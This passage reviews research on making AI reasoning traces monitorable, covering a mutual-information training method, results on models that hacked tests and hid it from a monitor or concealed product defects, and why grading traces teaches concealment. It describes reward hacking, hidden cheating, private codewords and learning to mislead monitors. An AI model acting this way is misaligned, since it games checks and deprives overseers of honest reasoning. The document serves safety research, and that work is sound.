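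Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead train for informative traces directly. Their objective is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. The model makes n attempts at each prompt, and attempt i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

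Here π is the probability the model assigns to an output, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The first logarithm uses the attempt's own trace, and the second uses the average over all n traces for that prompt.

Suppose there are four attempts and the output is one token. If the output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If it has probability 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero. The formula rewards only what distinguishes one attempt from another, so when a model always gives the same output, its trace gets no reward, however well it explains that output.

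The formula would also reward a private code. A model could write "vantage" before every program that cheats and "gloom" before every honest one, and its traces would predict its outputs well. Anwar and colleagues therefore use χ² divergence to limit how far the outputs that follow a given trace may move from those of the original model. If "vantage" did not lead to cheating before this training, giving it that meaning incurs a penalty. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that the gains have to come from the rest.

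Although the limit discourages new codes, it would tend to preserve whatever meanings a model like o3 had already given its odd vocabulary. This method therefore can't translate an unreadable trace into English.

### Three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons:

- GPT-OSS-120B, after training that penalised long answers.
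- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote programs to pass the visible tests without solving the problem, and had learned to hide this from a monitor.
- A copy of GPT-OSS-120B for customer support, trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that would lead to its shutdown.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortened traces:** monitorability on science questions, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
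| **Programming:** outputs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| **Programming:** cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| **Programming:** false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| **Customer support:** denials of real defects | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| **Customer support:** denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The original GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.79, so the training recovered a little over half of what the first model had lost. It added back about a fifth of the tokens that shortening had saved. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and added back more than a quarter of the saved tokens. A simpler reward for length was competitive on these problems, which suggests that the traces mainly needed to be longer.

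Length doesn't explain the other two results. The programming model's traces grew from 53 tokens to 237 on average. But a control model rewarded for length produced traces of 233 tokens, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The customer-support traces hardly changed in length.

Without the limit on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the programming model's cheating, but its false alarm rate rose to 20.1% and far fewer programs were correct. With the limit, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating, but cheating had become rarer, so the share of all attempts with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%.

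### What the mutual-information method improves

The formula rewards consistency between trace and output, as judged by the model itself, but has no term for readability. The traces stay readable because they started in English and the limit discourages new meanings. Three different judge models rated the lengthened GPT-OSS traces as more monitorable, using scores that combined how easy the text was to follow with how much of the reasoning it contained.

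Evidence that the training improved faithfulness is mixed. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution in its trace and then wrote a program that hard-coded the expected test results. Afterwards, the trace more often described what the program did. Cutting traces short also changed the outcome more than before in both the programming and customer-support models, so their outputs depended more on the text. When an undamaged model was tested on three sets of harmful requests, a monitor became better at predicting unsafe replies, but the measured influence of the trace did not increase.

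Anwar and colleagues also used Du and colleagues' method to look for passages that change the probability of the final answer. After training, the shortened GPT-OSS model had at least one such passage in 41.9% of its traces, up from 37.4%. The margins of error overlap substantially, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which a model does the same thing and describes it more openly, from "replacement", in which it writes a different trace and does something else. When they swapped traces between the old and new programming models, they found that most of the gain in correct programs came from the new traces, which the old model could also turn into correct code. The model had largely stopped cheating rather than started to admit it, so most of the gain doesn't show that it learned to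 explain the same computation better.

The predecessor to this work, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), proves that some mutual information between the trace and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The monitor also has to extract the information and draw the right conclusion from it. A trace in rot-13 could carry as much information about the output as one in English and still be useless to a monitor that can't read rot-13.

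### Making the answer depend on the trace alone

Another approach would be to make the model answer from the trace alone, by giving a fresh run the trace without the question and asking it for the answer. The model then couldn't ignore its trace and work from the question, as it can in ordinary generation. A row of dots would also be useless, because the fresh run wouldn't have the activations that the original run computed at the dots.

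Even so, the model could work out 42 in its activations and write only "the answer is 42" as its trace. The answer would then depend entirely on a text that explains nothing. Removing the answer from the trace would help, but the list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 would still pass, since a fresh run of the same model could subtract 10 from each number and continue the sequence. This approach guarantees that the trace contains enough information to produce the answer, but not that the trace is readable. It makes the trace faithful only in the narrow sense that the model really uses its contents.

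Limiting the computation between tokens would force more of the intermediate steps into the text. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose training a model to stop early, before its last layers, when the next token is easy to predict. They expect this to reduce hidden computation and make models write more. Stopping early is the reverse of looping the layers, and the extra tokens would probably make models slower on hard problems. The written steps would be smaller and easier to check, provided the model kept to ordinary language. However, a length penalty would encourage a compact code more strongly than it does without early stopping.

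### Rewarding text that another reader can use

A developer could also reward a model when a weaker model can use its trace. The weaker model might use the trace to predict whether the first model cheated, or to try to finish the problem with the answer removed.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, researchers added a reward for traces that let a monitor judge the output correctly. When several small models were trained on programming problems with this reward or the mutual-information reward, cheating stayed low and the monitor stayed accurate. Models trained only to avoid a monitor's suspicion ended up cheating. But Anwar and colleagues cite other work in which rewarding monitor accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to change its trace.

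This reward favours readability, at least for the chosen reader. The reader should come from a different model family, and ideally there should be several readers, to make sure the text isn't in a code that writer and reader share. The reward can also produce better derivations. It improves faithfulness less, since a model could solve the problem in its activations and then write a clear explanation for the weaker model. If the reader has to predict cheating, the trace has to show accurately whether the output cheats, but someone must first find out which outputs do. Hidden tests can do this in programming, but no such test exists for most of the misbehaviour that worries developers.

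### Why developers avoid grading traces

Penalising bad traces is the most obvious way to improve them, and the riskiest. If a monitor lowers the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat, the model can either stop cheating or stop writing down the plan. Leaving out the plan is often the smaller change, and it keeps any reward earned by cheating. The programming model in Anwar and colleagues' experiment learned to hide its cheating when it was penalised this way.

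Rewarding a model when its monitor is accurate has a different effect, because an open admission helps the monitor and so increases the model's reward. But the model also learns what that particular monitor looks for, and could later use that knowledge to mislead it. Anwar and colleagues use no monitor during training partly for this reason, though they say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace.

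Reasoning traces can come to look safer than they are even when training grades only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces a remedy for each problem and reports better monitorability and task performance than with regular training.

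A small amount of grading may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability. But it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading pressure would damage monitorability, and has kept its policy of not grading traces.

The mutual-information method would conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to traces, because the method's reward changes only the trace tokens. Anwar and colleagues see it as a separate stage after the usual training. They haven't yet shown that the gains persist after further training or in a model trying to evade its monitors.
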